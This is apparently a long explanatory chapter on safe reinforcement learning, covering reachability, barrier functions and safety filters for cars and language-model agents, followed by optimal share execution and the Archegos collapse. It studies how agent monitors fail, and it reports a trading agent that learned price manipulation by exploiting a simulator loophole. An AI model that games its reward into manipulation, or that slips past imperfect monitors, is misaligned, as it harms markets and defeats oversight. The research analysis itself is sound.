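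For the car at 20 m/s, a half-second plan would have to end with enough room to stop. At 35 metres, the plan can hold the car's speed, because it ends with exactly the 25 metres the car needs to stop. Any closer and the plan must include some braking. The choice of region matters because no half-second plan could meet a rule that the car must be at rest when the plan ends. Half a second of braking takes off only 4 m/s.

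Yang and colleagues also show that an engineer who knows the whole safe set only needs to require that the next state is in it.

### Measuring how much room is left

The safe set separates recoverable states from doomed ones but does not show how close a state is to the edge. The reachability value function does. It starts from a margin, ℓ(s), which is positive when the constraint holds and negative when it does not. For the car, the margin is the distance to the wall. The value of a state is the best achievable worst margin:

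V(s) = max over policies of [ min over time of ℓ(sₜ) ]

The safest policy for the car is full braking, and the smallest margin comes when it stops, so V is d − v²/2a. At 20 m/s, V is 5 metres when the wall is 30 metres away and −1 metre when it is 24 metres away. The safe set contains every state where V is zero or more.

This function has its own version of the Bellman equation:

V(s) = min { ℓ(s), max over a of V(s′) }

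Where the ordinary equation adds up rewards, this one keeps the smallest margin. A good result later cannot make up for a crash.

The standard way to calculate V exactly is to divide each state variable's range into a grid. With 100 values per variable, a grid for two variables has 10,000 points and a grid for six has a trillion. For larger problems, researchers train a neural network to approximate V, usually with a discount factor so that repeated updates converge.

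A control barrier function is a cheaper test of a single step. It is a function b(s) that is negative wherever the state breaks a constraint, and for which some action always satisfies

b(s′) ≥ (1 − α) · b(s)

with α between 0 and 1. If b starts at zero or above, it can never become negative. Suppose b is d − v²/2a, α is 0.1, and the car acts ten times a second. The spare distance may then shrink by at most 10% a step. At 20 m/s and 45 metres from the wall, the car has 20 metres to spare, and holding its speed for one step uses exactly 2 of them. At 43 metres it has 18 to spare, so it must brake gently, at about 0.8 m/s². A rule that only required the car to stay in the safe set would let it continue at full speed until 27 metres.

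Finding a valid barrier function is the hard part. Yang and colleagues tested barriers that require a car at speed v to be at least kv² from the obstacle. If the brakes slow the car at 10 m/s², a k of 0.05 gives the exact safe set. With a k of 0.5, a car travelling at 10 m/s must stay 50 metres from the obstacle, although it can stop in 5. With a k below 0.05, the barrier would classify some states as safe when a crash is already certain.

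In the same study, Yang and colleagues trained a neural network to brake by reinforcement learning and mapped the starting states from which it avoided a crash. With ten-step constraints, the region of safe starting states was small after 10 training iterations, and the car crashed from high speeds. After 10,000 iterations, the region was close to that of the best planning controller. The training rule improved the reward in states where the policy was already safe and reduced the danger elsewhere.

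The braking problem has only two state variables and a known solution, so Yang and colleagues could draw the true boundary and compare their results with it. A designer who trains a policy for a more complicated machine usually has no true boundary to compare against.

### A limit at every step or on the total

Much research on safe reinforcement learning uses a weaker kind of constraint. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost, c(s), to the usual rewards, and requires

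E[ Σ γᵗ · c(sₜ) ] ≤ budget

where E stands for the average over everything that might happen. If a collision costs 1 and the budget is 0.01 per trip, a policy that crashes on one trip in 200 satisfies the constraint. Discounting weakens it further. With a γ of 0.99, a crash 500 steps from now counts for only 0.0066. At ten steps a second, a policy that is certain to crash in 50 seconds would be within the budget.

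This kind of constraint suits fuel use, wear or delays, where a good day can offset a bad one, but it does not suit collisions. Yang and colleagues note that the two kinds of constraint are equivalent when the budget is zero, since no cost can then occur at any step. They also describe a method by Sootla and colleagues that adds the remaining budget to the state. This turns the limit on the total into a limit at every step and lets the agent see how much of the budget its earlier actions have used.

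In a random environment, there may be no policy that can guarantee a constraint always holds. A designer can then limit the probability of breaking it at any point during a task, which is still stricter than limiting the average cost.

### Safety filters

A designer can use the safe set without rebuilding the system that chooses the actions, by adding a safety filter between that system and the world. The filter has three parts: a monitor that checks each proposed action, a fallback policy that takes over if the action is unsafe, and a rule for switching between the system and the fallback policy.

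The monitor can calculate where the proposed action would leave the car after 0.1 seconds, and whether it could still stop from there. At 27 metres, it lets the car hold its speed of 20 m/s, because the car will be at 25 metres at the next check and can still stop. At 26 metres, the fallback policy brakes, because holding speed would leave the car at 24 metres, too close to stop. The filter doesn't need to know why the driver or program wanted to continue.

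The full safe set is often too hard to calculate, so many filters start from a fallback policy that engineers already trust. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three such designs. One of them, model predictive shielding, simulates the usual policy for one step and the fallback policy after that. If the simulated path keeps every constraint and ends in a region where the system can stay, the filter allows the step.

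These filters tend to be too cautious because they test whether the fallback would work, not whether the usual policy is safe. Suppose the obstacle blocks only one of two lanes, and the usual policy is about to steer round it. The fallback is to brake in a straight line. At 26 metres, braking one step later would fail, so model predictive shielding brakes now. A second design, gatekeeper, also simulates following the usual policy for longer before switching to the fallback. If the simulation shows that the car would steer into the free lane and be able to brake there, gatekeeper can let the car continue. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper leaves the usual policy alone in every state where model predictive shielding does, and possibly in more.

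The third design uses a barrier function to find the smallest change to the proposed action that keeps the fallback available, so the car might brake a little instead of as hard as possible.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, lists what a filter needs in practice. The state estimate must be fresh, and the filter must act early enough to allow for delays in sensing and switching. At 20 m/s, a half-second delay adds 10 metres to the stopping distance. The filter also needs a fallback for when its own calculation fails and a rule for handing control back, without which it may switch back and forth too often.

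### Language models that drive and shop

In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) built a safety filter for language-model agents. They argue that most guardrails check the text of an output, although the harm comes from what happens afterwards. They trained their filter, ReGuard, a version of the small model Llama-3.2-1B, on simulated outcomes to estimate the reachability value of each action. ReGuard uses this estimate both to monitor the agent and to run the fallback policy, which picks the action with the highest value.

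In the driving test, a car that cannot brake moves at a constant speed along a track with two obstacles. At each step, the model reads a description of the car's position and chooses whether to steer left, steer right or go straight. Pandya and colleagues first let each system do all the steering. They compared ReGuard with larger models that were only prompted, and with a "privileged" controller that received the car's exact position as numbers and served as an upper bound.

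| System | Reached the end safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged controller | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 23.4% | 70.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 22.8% | 76.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 22.3% | 72.5% |

ReGuard trained for 66 hours on this track, while the prompted models had no training on it. The comparison therefore shows how much training on outcomes can add to a small model, but it is weaker evidence of what a larger model could learn.

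A further test suggests that the quality of the training signal matters most. Pandya and colleagues trained the same small model to choose actions that another language model judged safe, and it succeeded on 44.4% of runs. It succeeded on 81.9% when the privileged controller supplied the correct action instead.

ReGuard's monitor was too permissive. It approved 99% of the actions from which its fallback policy could recover, but flagged only 56% of those from which the policy could not. GPT-5 was too strict, flagging 92% of the unsafe actions but approving only 2% of the safe ones.

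The shopping test has the same structure as the braking problem. A cart holds up to ten items, and the agent can remove five before checkout, when the total must not exceed $50. A cart is in the safe set if using all the remaining removals on the most expensive items would bring the total to $50 or less.

Suppose the items cost $40, $30, $25, $20, $18, $17, $16 and $14. Removing the five most expensive leaves a total of $47. If the agent removes the $14 item first, the lowest total it can reach with its other four removals is $51. That first removal makes failure certain, even though the agent has not broken any rule yet.

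ReGuard and GPT-4o each kept within the budget for seven of the eight carts tested, and three small Llama models did so for four or five. With so few carts, the gap could be due to chance, because an agent whose true success rate is five in eight (62.5%) would get at least seven right about 14% of the time. GPT-4o's result also shows that special training is unnecessary when the safe policy is as simple as removing the most expensive items first.

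In a third test, ReGuard could only advise the driver, which was played by another language model. Pandya and colleagues told ReGuard which way to steer, so its task was to persuade the driver. It stepped in only when the driver's intended action looked unsafe, which was 62% of the time. The share of runs that ended safely rose from 44.9% to 64.2%. With a driver that did the opposite of the advice unless it sounded urgent, the share rose from 26.4% to 41.6%.

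### When refusing or stopping causes harm

A typical guardrail blocks an action when it detects danger. In control terms, refusal is a fallback policy that always does nothing, and it works only if doing nothing leads to a state in the safe set. This is usually true for a chatbot that declines to answer, but not for a program that stops steering a moving car or a shopping agent that stops removing items before an automatic checkout. Halting a trading system that holds large positions leaves its owner exposed to later price changes.

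Pandya and colleagues tested this by adding filters to three language models of different sizes that drove the car. One filter stopped the run when a monitor they had trained predicted that the next action would cause a crash. It had the lowest failure rate of any filter, but only because it ended the simulation before the car crashed. The share of runs that reached the end was no higher than without a filter.

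They then replaced the stop with a recovery policy that had completed 81.9% of runs when it did all the steering, but the success rate still did not improve much. The monitor looked only one step ahead, and by the time it raised an alarm, it was often too late to save the car. ReGuard did better with all three models because its monitor had learned when its own fallback policy still had time to work.

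A guardrail can also correct an action instead of blocking it. *LEANGUARD* (2026) checks an agent's calls to software tools against a written policy. When a call breaks the policy, the program searches for an edit that preserves the user's intent, and proves that the edited call is allowed. Some actions, such as deleting data that has no backup, cannot be repaired once they have happened.

### Tests with newer models

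Pandya and colleagues compared ReGuard with models from 2024 and 2025, and they ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Those models' driving scores are weak evidence of how well the leading models of late 2026 would drive.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues tested newer models with a different kind of filter in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026). Following a method from *SafePred* (2026), they used a language model to forecast the consequences of a proposed action. Unlike those in Pandya and colleagues' ReGuard, the forecasts were not trained on simulated outcomes. The strictest version blocked any action with a dangerous forecast and prompted the agent to propose another. The agents worked on digital office tasks and simulated household chores. The table shows each result without the filter and then with it.

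| Model | Office tasks: safety score | Office tasks: completion score | Chores completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

The filter improved safety in the office tasks for all four models, but in the chores it clearly helped only one. In the office tasks, it also used about 6.3 times as many tokens, the units of text a model processes. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. In another version, the agent could ask for a forecast, and GPT-5.6-Terra never did so during the chores, yet it safely completed 22.0% of them, compared with 27.5% without the filter.

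Zhao and colleagues found that forecasts of risk became less reliable further ahead, where they matter most for a safety filter. For Qwen3.5-27B, they also replaced the forecasts with actual results by first running each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment. The safety score was 84.7, about the same as with ordinary forecasts, and the agent still broke rules later in some tasks. The braking problem shows how this can happen. At 26 metres, holding the car's speed for one more step passes any test that checks only that step.

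A safety score needs a measure of success beside it, because an agent that gets almost nothing done has few chances to break a rule. When Zhao and colleagues inverted the forecasts, Qwen's safety score rose to 90.1, the highest in that comparison, while its completion score fell to 13.7.

### Model error, size and the need for a simulator

A safe set is reliable only if the model used to compute it is accurate. On a wet road, the brakes might slow the car at only 4 m/s² instead of 8, so it would need 50 metres to stop from 20 m/s. A filter designed for a dry road would start braking only 25 metres from the wall, and the car would hit it at 14 m/s. The designer can assume the worst road conditions the car might encounter, but then the car will brake much earlier than it needs to on dry days.

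Yang and colleagues explain that engineers can prove a barrier function correct mainly in systems with few variables and known dynamics. Neural networks can handle more variables, but training errors may leave doomed states inside the region the network marks as safe. *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applies barrier functions to the internal states of a language model, and its guarantees hold only if the learned barrier captures what the designer meant by "safe".

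ReGuard has no formal guarantee either. It also needs a simulator that reliably detects failures, which Pandya and colleagues say is still lacking for many agent tasks. And it learns only one fixed definition of failure, such as exceeding a budget of $50.

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) builds a filter from logs of an agent's past behaviour instead of using a simulator. Engineers choose a few yes-or-no facts to describe the agent's situation, and the method uses the logs to estimate how actions change them. It then calculates an upper limit on the probability of irreversible harm during a task of limited length. At a chosen level of confidence, this limit holds for any agent that acts through the filter. The paper tests one filter with a scripted agent and three language models. But the engineers still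 have to choose the right facts. If they recorded whether the car was touching the wall, but not its speed, the method would treat 24 metres and 26 metres as the same state.

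## Selling a large block of shares

People who trade in a market affect its prices. Suppose a fund must sell 100,000 shares, now priced at $50 each, within ten days. Only a limited number of buyers will pay close to $50 at any moment, so the more shares the fund sells at once, the less it gets for each.

Price impact is the change in price caused by the fund's own sales. Traders measure the cost of the whole order by its implementation shortfall, which is the value of the shares at the starting price minus the money the sales bring in.

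In the simplest case, each share sold on a given day lowers that day's price by $0.00001, and the price recovers overnight. If the fund sells all 100,000 shares on the first day, the price falls by $1 and the shortfall is $100,000. If it sells 10,000 shares a day for ten days, the price falls by $0.10 each day and the shortfall is $1,000 a day, or $10,000 in total.

Bertsimas and Lo (1998), in *Optimal Control of Execution Costs*, used dynamic programming to find the cheapest way to trade a block within a fixed number of periods. In the simplest case, the state is the number of days left and the number of shares left. With one day left, the fund must sell all its remaining shares, w, at a cost of ηw², where η is the $0.00001. With two days left, selling q shares today costs ηq² and selling the rest tomorrow costs η(w − q)², so the total is lowest when q is half of w. In general, with n days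 left, the fund should sell 1/n of its remaining shares, and the lowest possible total cost is ηw²/n.

### How long the impact lasts

Impact that disappears before the next sale, as in this example, is called temporary. Some of the fall may instead be permanent, for instance because other traders notice the selling and offer less. Suppose each share sold also permanently lowers the price by $0.000001. The price is then $0.10 lower by the end of the order. If it falls steadily as the fund sells, the average share brings in $0.05 less, which adds $5,000 to the cost. This amount is the same for every schedule, so it does not affect the choice between them.

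Impact can also fade gradually as new orders arrive, as in the model of Obizhaeva and Wang (2013). If half of the remaining price drop carries over from each day to the next, ten equal sales cost about $18,000 instead of $10,000, because most of them start from a price that earlier sales have already lowered. The fund does slightly better by selling more on the first and last days, because no earlier sale has lowered the first day's price and the last day's sale can't lower the price of a later one. The state must now include how much of the earlier drop remains, since leaving it out would amount to assuming that the market recovers fully by each morning.

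### The risk of waiting

Doubling the number of days halves the cost of temporary impact, so the fund would take as long as possible if only cost mattered. But until it sells the shares, it bears the risk that the price will move for reasons unrelated to the fund.

Almgren and Chriss (1999), in *Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions*, added this risk to the problem. In their model the price follows a random walk, so past changes do not help to predict later ones. With temporary impact alone and one sale a day, the average cost E and its variance V are

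E = η · Σ nₖ²

V = σ² · Σ xₖ²

Here nₖ is the number of shares sold on day k, xₖ is the number left afterwards, and σ is the typical size of a daily price change. The trader chooses the schedule that minimises E + λV, where λ measures how much the trader dislikes risk. If the fund starts with X shares and has N days, the best schedule is

xₖ = X · sinh(κ(N − k)) / sinh(κN)

where sinh is the hyperbolic sine, and κ is the positive solution of 2(cosh κ − 1) = λσ²/η. A larger κ means faster selling. It rises with risk aversion and volatility, and falls when impact is more expensive.

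The table applies this to the fund's shares, assuming that the price typically moves by $0.50 a day.

| Risk aversion, λ | Sold on day 1 | Sold on day 10 | Average cost | Standard deviation of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | $10,000 | $84,400 |
| 0.000001 | 16,000 | 6,800 | $10,900 | $71,600 |
| 0.00001 | 39,000 | 700 | $24,300 | $38,400 |
| Sell everything at once | 100,000 | 0 | $100,000 | $0 |

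A fund that ignores risk sells equal amounts in each period. The schedule in the second row costs 9% more on average, but the standard deviation of its cost is 15% lower. Almgren and Chriss show that a small enough shift from equal sales towards earlier ones always reduces risk by a larger proportion than it raises the average cost, so a trader with any aversion to risk should sell somewhat faster at the start.

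They also define a natural time scale for a sale, 1/κ, which does not depend on the deadline. It is the time the fund's holdings would take to fall to about 37% of their starting level if there were no deadline: 6.3 days in the second row and 2.0 days in the third. This assumes that the fund can choose its pace. A borrower may lose that choice if lenders force a sale, as happened at Archegos in 2021.

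Unlike the reservoir owner, the fund in this model gains nothing by waiting to see the next day's price, because today's price doesn't help predict tomorrow's change. If the fund recalculates the schedule on day four from the shares it has left, it gets the rest of the original schedule. Almgren and Chriss also estimated how much a trader could gain by reacting to price changes if they were correlated. In an example based on a sale of one million shares, the gain ranged from $19 to $2,571 a day, and it did not grow with the size of the block.

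Some traders prefer instead to minimise value at risk, the loss they have, say, a 95% chance of not exceeding. Almgren and Chriss found that a trader who does this and recalculates halfway through will choose a different schedule from the one planned at the start. Strotz described the same time inconsistency in people who plan their spending.

### Profits from pushing the price

In a model of price impact, buying raises the price and selling lowers it. Such a model can contain a loophole that lets a trader buy shares, push the price up and sell at a profit without knowing anything about the company.

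Huberman and Stanzl (2004), in *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage*, define price manipulation as a series of trades that ends with the same holdings it started with and makes a profit on average, whatever the trader's intent. They prove that if permanent impact works the same way at all times, it must be proportional to trade size to rule out manipulation.

To see why, suppose permanent impact grows with the square root of a trade's size. If trading 100 shares moves the price by $0.01, trading 1,000 moves it by about $0.032. A trader who buys 100 shares ten times pays between $0.01 and $0.10 above the starting price, or $0.055 on average, and raises the price by $0.10 in total. Selling all 1,000 shares in one trade lowers it by only $0.032, so the trader sells at about $0.068 above the starting price and makes $13. If impact were proportional to size, the single sale would return the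 price to its starting level, and the trader would lose $55.

Temporary impact need not be proportional to trade size, because it does not raise the price at which the trader later sells. But even with proportional impact, a trader can profit from moving the price if the market's depth changes over time. In an example from Huberman and Stanzl, the price starts at $10 and rises by $1 for each share bought in the first two periods, while trades in the third period have no impact. A trader who buys one share at $11 and another at $12 can then sell both at $12, for a profit of $1. Ruling this out requires that trading not become cheaper too quickly.

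Gatheral (2010), in *No-dynamic-arbitrage and market impact*, extends the analysis to impact that fades. He shows that, to rule out manipulation, how impact varies with size must be compatible with how it decays. Exponential decay, in which the same fraction disappears in each period, rules out manipulation only if impact is proportional to size. Guéant (2013) argues in *Permanent market impact can be nonlinear* that permanent impact does not have to be linear.

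These conditions matter to anyone who trains a trading program in a simulator, because the program may learn to exploit a loophole in the simulator, whether or not real markets have it too. In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) simulated a market with strongly nonlinear permanent impact. Their agent had 21 steps to trade and was required to end with no shares. After 500 training episodes, it bought throughout the first 20 steps and sold everything at the last.

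At medium volatility, this strategy made a small but statistically significant profit over 1,000 test runs. The main comparison method was given the correct form of the price model but had to estimate its parameters from data. It lost money with 500 sample orders and made about a fifth of the agent's profit with 5,000. At low volatility, the method with 5,000 orders did better than the agent, and at high volatility neither made a reliable profit.

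The experiment is weaker evidence that the agent discovered manipulation by itself, because the rules forced the final sale and the reward in the first 20 steps credited the agent with the value of the shares it bought. When Tsaknaki and colleagues reversed the sign of that term, the agent sold first instead. They still show that maximising a reward can lead to manipulation when a market allows it, and they recommend building explicit rules against manipulation into such programs.

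### How impact grows with order size

The simplest case assumed that selling twice as many shares lowers the price twice as much. Measurements of large orders, which traders usually split into many small ones, point to a slower increase known as the square-root law:

price change = c · σ · √(Q/V)

Here Q is the size of the whole order, V is the market's daily trading volume, σ is daily volatility, and c is a constant, often close to one. An order four times as large moves the price only twice as far. Its total cost is about eight times as high, compared with sixteen times if impact were proportional to size.

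*Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (Sato and Kanazawa, 2024) reports the most thorough test. Sato and Kanazawa used records of every order on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from January 2012 to November 2019, including codes that let them follow individual trading desks. They treated a run of market orders in the same direction from one desk as a single large order, and kept only stocks with more than 100,000 of these large orders.

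This gave 2,299 measurements, with each stock counted separately before and after the exchange updated its system in 2015. The average exponent was 0.489, where 0.5 is an exact square root and 1 is proportional. In simulated data with an exponent of exactly 0.5, the same method also gave 0.489, so Sato and Kanazawa put the corrected average at 0.500, with a standard error of 0.002. The exponents varied between stocks about as much as chance alone would produce. Among 1,293 individual desks, the average was 0.493.

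The study also tested two theories in which the exponent depends on how the sizes of large orders are distributed in each stock, and found no such relationship. The constant c did vary between stocks, and averaged 0.842. If the fund's shares had this value of c and a daily volume of one million, selling 100,000 of them would lower the price by about $0.13, and selling 400,000 by about $0.27.

Evidence from other markets is consistent with this but less direct, because public data rarely identify who placed each order. *Generating realistic metaorders from public data* (2025) assigned trades at random to imaginary traders and recovered the square-root law for European stock-index futures and several Paris stocks. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (Vasaikar, 2026) reconstructed large orders in Apple shares over 178 trading days. A square-root curve fitted better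 than a straight line or a logarithm, but the study covers one stock and fixed the exponent at 0.5 instead of estimating it.

Researchers still disagree about why the law holds. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) found that artificial large orders, made by scrambling the traders' identities in the Tokyo data, had the same impact as real ones. This suggests that the law comes from the mechanics of trading, not from what large investors know. However, the paper does not explain why the impact of a single market order should also follow a square root. Bonart's recent explanation assumes that an order's average impact is about as large as the random price variation associated with it. *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* (2026) objects that the two can be completely different.

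The law is consistent with Huberman and Stanzl's result because it describes the total price change at the end of an order, and part of that change later fades. But a programmer who applied the square root to each small trade and made the effect permanent would create the loophole in the example above.

### What recorded prices leave out

The usual way to test a trading policy is a backtest, which runs it on recorded market data. In a recording, the fund's sales reduce its holdings but leave every later price unchanged. The plan to sell all 100,000 shares at once would therefore appear to bring in the full $5 million. A program trained on the recording would learn to wait for a high price and then sell everything at once, which is the most expensive choice in the simplest case.

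More data of the same kind cannot fix this, because each recording shows only what happened after the trades people actually made. Espana, Hafsi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reinforcement Learning in Queue-Reactive Models* that finding a good policy requires knowing what would have happened after different trades. The error is small for a trader who sells 100 shares of a heavily traded stock, but grows with the size of the order.

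A partial solution is to add an estimate of the agent's impact to the recorded prices. *Diverse Approaches to Optimal Execution Schedule Generation* (2026) adjusts each historical price for the immediate effect of the agent's current trade and the remaining effect of its earlier trades.

*Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments* (Abbade and Costa, 2026) shows how much accounting for market impact can change an agent's behaviour. Abbade and Costa trained agents to trade NASDAQ 100 stocks and kept data from 2025 for the final test. They compared a flat fee of 0.1% per trade with a model in which costs rise with the size of the trade. Under the flat fee, one agent, trained with TD3 on default settings, spent $200,000 a day on trading costs and replaced 19% of its portfolio daily. Under the impact model, it spent $8,000 a day and replaced 1%, while its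 total return fell only from 22% to 18%.

After tuning, the best agent under the flat fee, trained with a method called PPO, returned 34%, but only 25% under the impact model. The TD3 agent returned 24% under the flat fee and 30% under the impact model. The flat-fee returns do not show what those agents would have earned in practice, because the test charged them the same unrealistic fee. The results therefore show that the cost model can change which agent looks best, but not how much money a better model would save. The permanent part of Abbade and Costa's impact model is proportional to trade size and decays exponentially, a combination that fits Gatheral's condition.

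### Training in a market that reacts

Adding an impact formula to a recording doesn't change the orders that other traders place. A reactive simulator generates other traders' orders during the test, so those orders can depend on what the agent has done.

Espana and colleagues used a simulator based on the order book, the list of offers to buy and sell at each price. The offers at each price form a queue. New offers arrive and existing ones are cancelled or filled at random, at rates that depend on the queue's length. The team took these rates from earlier work on France Télécom shares between 2010 and 2012. If the agent buys every share offered at the lowest selling price, the price rises, and the simulator then refills the book.

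The agent's effect on the price in this simulator depends on how it trades, although no impact formula was programmed in. After the agent buys all the shares offered at the lowest price, the price jumps and then tends to fall back. After it buys half of them, the price does not move at first but tends to drift upwards.

The agent had to buy 25 units of shares in ten minutes. Every 25 seconds, it could buy all, half or none of the shares queued at the lowest selling price. It saw the time, its progress, the price and the lengths of the queues at the best buying and selling prices. After about 500,000 training episodes, Espana and colleagues compared it with fixed rules in 20,000 new episodes. The table converts the results to ticks (the smallest possible price steps) per unit bought.

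| Strategy | Average cost per unit |
|---|---|
| Trained agent | 1.04 ticks |
| Buy the whole queue at every fourth step | 1.60 ticks |
| Buy half the queue at every second step | 1.37 ticks |
| Buy equal amounts over time | 1.46 ticks |

On average, the agent paid 24% less than the best fixed rule and 29% less than a schedule of equal purchases. Equal purchases are the best schedule in the Almgren–Chriss model for a trader who ignores risk. The agent's results varied more between episodes than those of the best fixed rule. It finished early when many shares were on offer and waited when few were.

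None of the fixed rules used queue lengths to decide when to trade. A simple rule that bought more when the queue was long might have closed part of the gap, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain required reinforcement learning. The agent was also trained and tested in the same simulator with the same settings. It could do worse in a real market if other traders learned to recognise its pattern.

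In *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders*, Cheridito and Weiss (2025) gave their agent more ways to trade. It could accept the current price or post an offer and wait for someone to take it. They tested it in simulated markets with three kinds of trader: some placed random orders, others reacted to imbalances in the order book, and one was trying to complete a large trade of its own. The agent did better than the standard strategies they compared it with. Such simulators still leave out much real market behavior, including crashes, which can occur in other simulations when many agents react to one another.

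The survey *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026) considers execution one of the more promising uses of reinforcement learning in finance, because the task has a clear target and is naturally sequential. It recommends comparing an agent with a schedule that must complete the same order using the same information. It also warns that an agent trained on data from one exchange may learn that exchange's fees and queueing rules instead of a generally good policy.

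A low average cost can also hide unfinished orders. The survey notes that leaving an order unfinished may be unacceptable when the order is meant to reduce risk. Espana and colleagues' agent failed to finish in 0.045% of episodes, with 1.44 units left on average, and they added the cost of a final trade to its results. That trade was always possible in their simulator, but a fund selling in a falling market may not find enough buyers.

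## Archegos, 2021: purchases that raised the buyer's own borrowing power

Lenders limit how much a borrowing fund can hold, and that limit depends on the prices of the shares the fund already owns. Archegos Capital Management, which invested the personal fortune of New York fund manager Bill Hwang, was large enough to move those prices. Its own money grew from $1.6 billion to more than $36 billion in less than a year, but it lost about three-quarters of that in three days in March 2021.

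### How a borrowing limit moves with the price

Leverage is the size of a position divided by the investor's own money in it. If lenders allow leverage of up to 5, a fund with $20 of its own can borrow $80 and hold $100 of shares.

If the price rises by 5%, the shares are worth $105. The debt is still $80, so the fund's own money is now $25, which supports a position of $125. The fund can buy another $20 of shares. If the price falls by 5% instead, the shares are worth $95 and the fund's own money is $15, which supports only $75. The fund must sell $20 of shares.

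In general, if the leverage limit is L and the fund is at that limit, a price change of r on a position of P leads to a trade of

(L − 1) · r · P

For a fund that does not borrow, L is 1 and the trade is zero. A fund that borrows can choose not to buy after a rise, but after a fall it must sell or add spare cash. If it does neither, its lenders can close the position, which is called liquidation.

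### When the fund's own trades move the price

Suppose a trade worth 1% of the fund's position moves the price by m percent. After a 1% rise, a fund with a limit of 5 can buy shares worth 4% of its position. This raises the price by another 4m percent, which lets the fund buy more. Each rise is 4m times as large as the one before. If 4m is less than 1, the rises shrink toward zero and add up to 1/(1 − 4m) percent.

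| m | First rise | Second | Third | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.4% | 0.16% | 1.7% |
| 0.2 | 1% | 0.8% | 0.64% | 5% |
| 0.3 | 1% | 1.2% | 1.44% | No limit |

The loop grows without bound once m reaches 0.25, or 1/(L − 1) for a leverage limit of L. The same arithmetic applies when prices fall and the fund has to sell.

The value of m depends on the size of the fund's position as well as on the market. If each dollar traded moves the price by the same percentage, m grows in proportion to the position. A fund that starts with a $100 position and an m of 0.1 has an m of 0.3 once it holds $300. Its purchases can therefore move it from the stable range into the unstable one even if its leverage never exceeds 5.

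This calculation ignores the position's growth during the loop, and assumes that the fund always trades up to its limit and that price impact is permanent. If the impact fades, the loop is weaker, but the fund has to keep buying to hold the price up. A real upward loop also ends when lenders refuse more credit or enough other investors sell.

Markus Brunnermeier and Lasse Pedersen (2009) analysed such loops in *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity*. In what they call a loss spiral, falling prices reduce traders' own money, so the traders sell, and prices fall further. In a margin spiral, lenders also demand more margin, the money a trader must put up for each dollar of shares, in response to the turbulence. If the price falls by 5% and the lenders cut the leverage limit from 5 to 4, the fund's remaining $15 supports only $60 of shares, so it must sell $35 of shares instead of the $20 required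 under the old limit.

Lenders in the model may not be able to tell whether a price fell because of bad news or forced selling. Higher margins protect each lender but can make the fall worse. Many funds that hold the same shares with borrowed money can together produce the same spiral, even if no single fund is large.

In Markov decision process terms, the borrowing limit helps determine the action set, A(s). The fund's past purchases changed the price, and the price determines how much more the fund can buy or must sell.

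### How Archegos grew

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, sued Archegos, Hwang and three colleagues in April 2022. The SEC's *Complaint* (2022) describes the fund's trading in detail. Its figures are allegations, although a jury later convicted Hwang in a parallel criminal case.

Archegos made most of its bets through total return swaps. In a swap, a bank pays the fund if a share rises and the fund pays the bank if it falls, so the fund gains or loses as if it owned the share. The fund also deposits margin as security. The bank typically buys the shares itself to offset its side of the bet, so a swap can push up the share price much as an ordinary purchase does. However, the bank appears as the shareholder. According to the SEC, Archegos generally switched to swaps when it neared 5% of a company's shares, the level at which it would have had to disclose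 its holding.

When prices rose, Archegos could withdraw its gains in cash or leave them with the bank as a buffer. The table shows how quickly its own money and its total bets grew.

| Date | Own money | Gross exposure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 31, 2020 | $1.6 billion | $10.2 billion | 6.4 |
| January 1, 2021 | $7.7 billion | $54 billion | 7.0 |
| March 22, 2021 | $36 billion | $160 billion | 4.4 |

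Gross exposure includes bets on falling prices as well as rising ones, so the ratio is only a rough measure of leverage. The ratio fell sharply in the last three months because rising prices had added so much to the fund's own money. This made the fund's borrowing look more moderate just as its positions were becoming hardest to sell.

Archegos's largest holding was the media company ViacomCBS. At the start of January 2021, it had exposure to 185 million ViacomCBS shares, at about $36 each. By March 22 the price was about $100, and Archegos had gained $11.8 billion on those shares alone, more than all the money it had on January 1. It had meanwhile raised its exposure from 185 million shares to 286 million, which it estimated was more than half of those outstanding.

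Hwang knew that his trades moved prices. When an analyst asked in June 2020 whether a rise in ViacomCBS was a sign of strength, he replied, "No. It is a sign of me buying." In early 2021, Archegos often accounted for more than 20% of a day's trading in its largest holdings, and sometimes for more than 40%. The SEC also alleges that Archegos bought heavily in the last half-hour of the day because the banks used closing prices to calculate margin, so a higher close would let it buy more the next day.

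Other factors also influenced these prices. According to Law360's *USA v. HWANG*, a timeline of the criminal case, a key prosecution witness agreed that Oprah Winfrey's interview with Prince Harry and Meghan Markle had at one point lifted ViacomCBS's share price. A month after the March peak, the price was back to about $42, close to its level in early January. This suggests that Archegos's buying had supported much of the rise, but the fall is not an exact measure of that effect because the forced sales after the fund's collapse also lowered the price.

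### Three days in March

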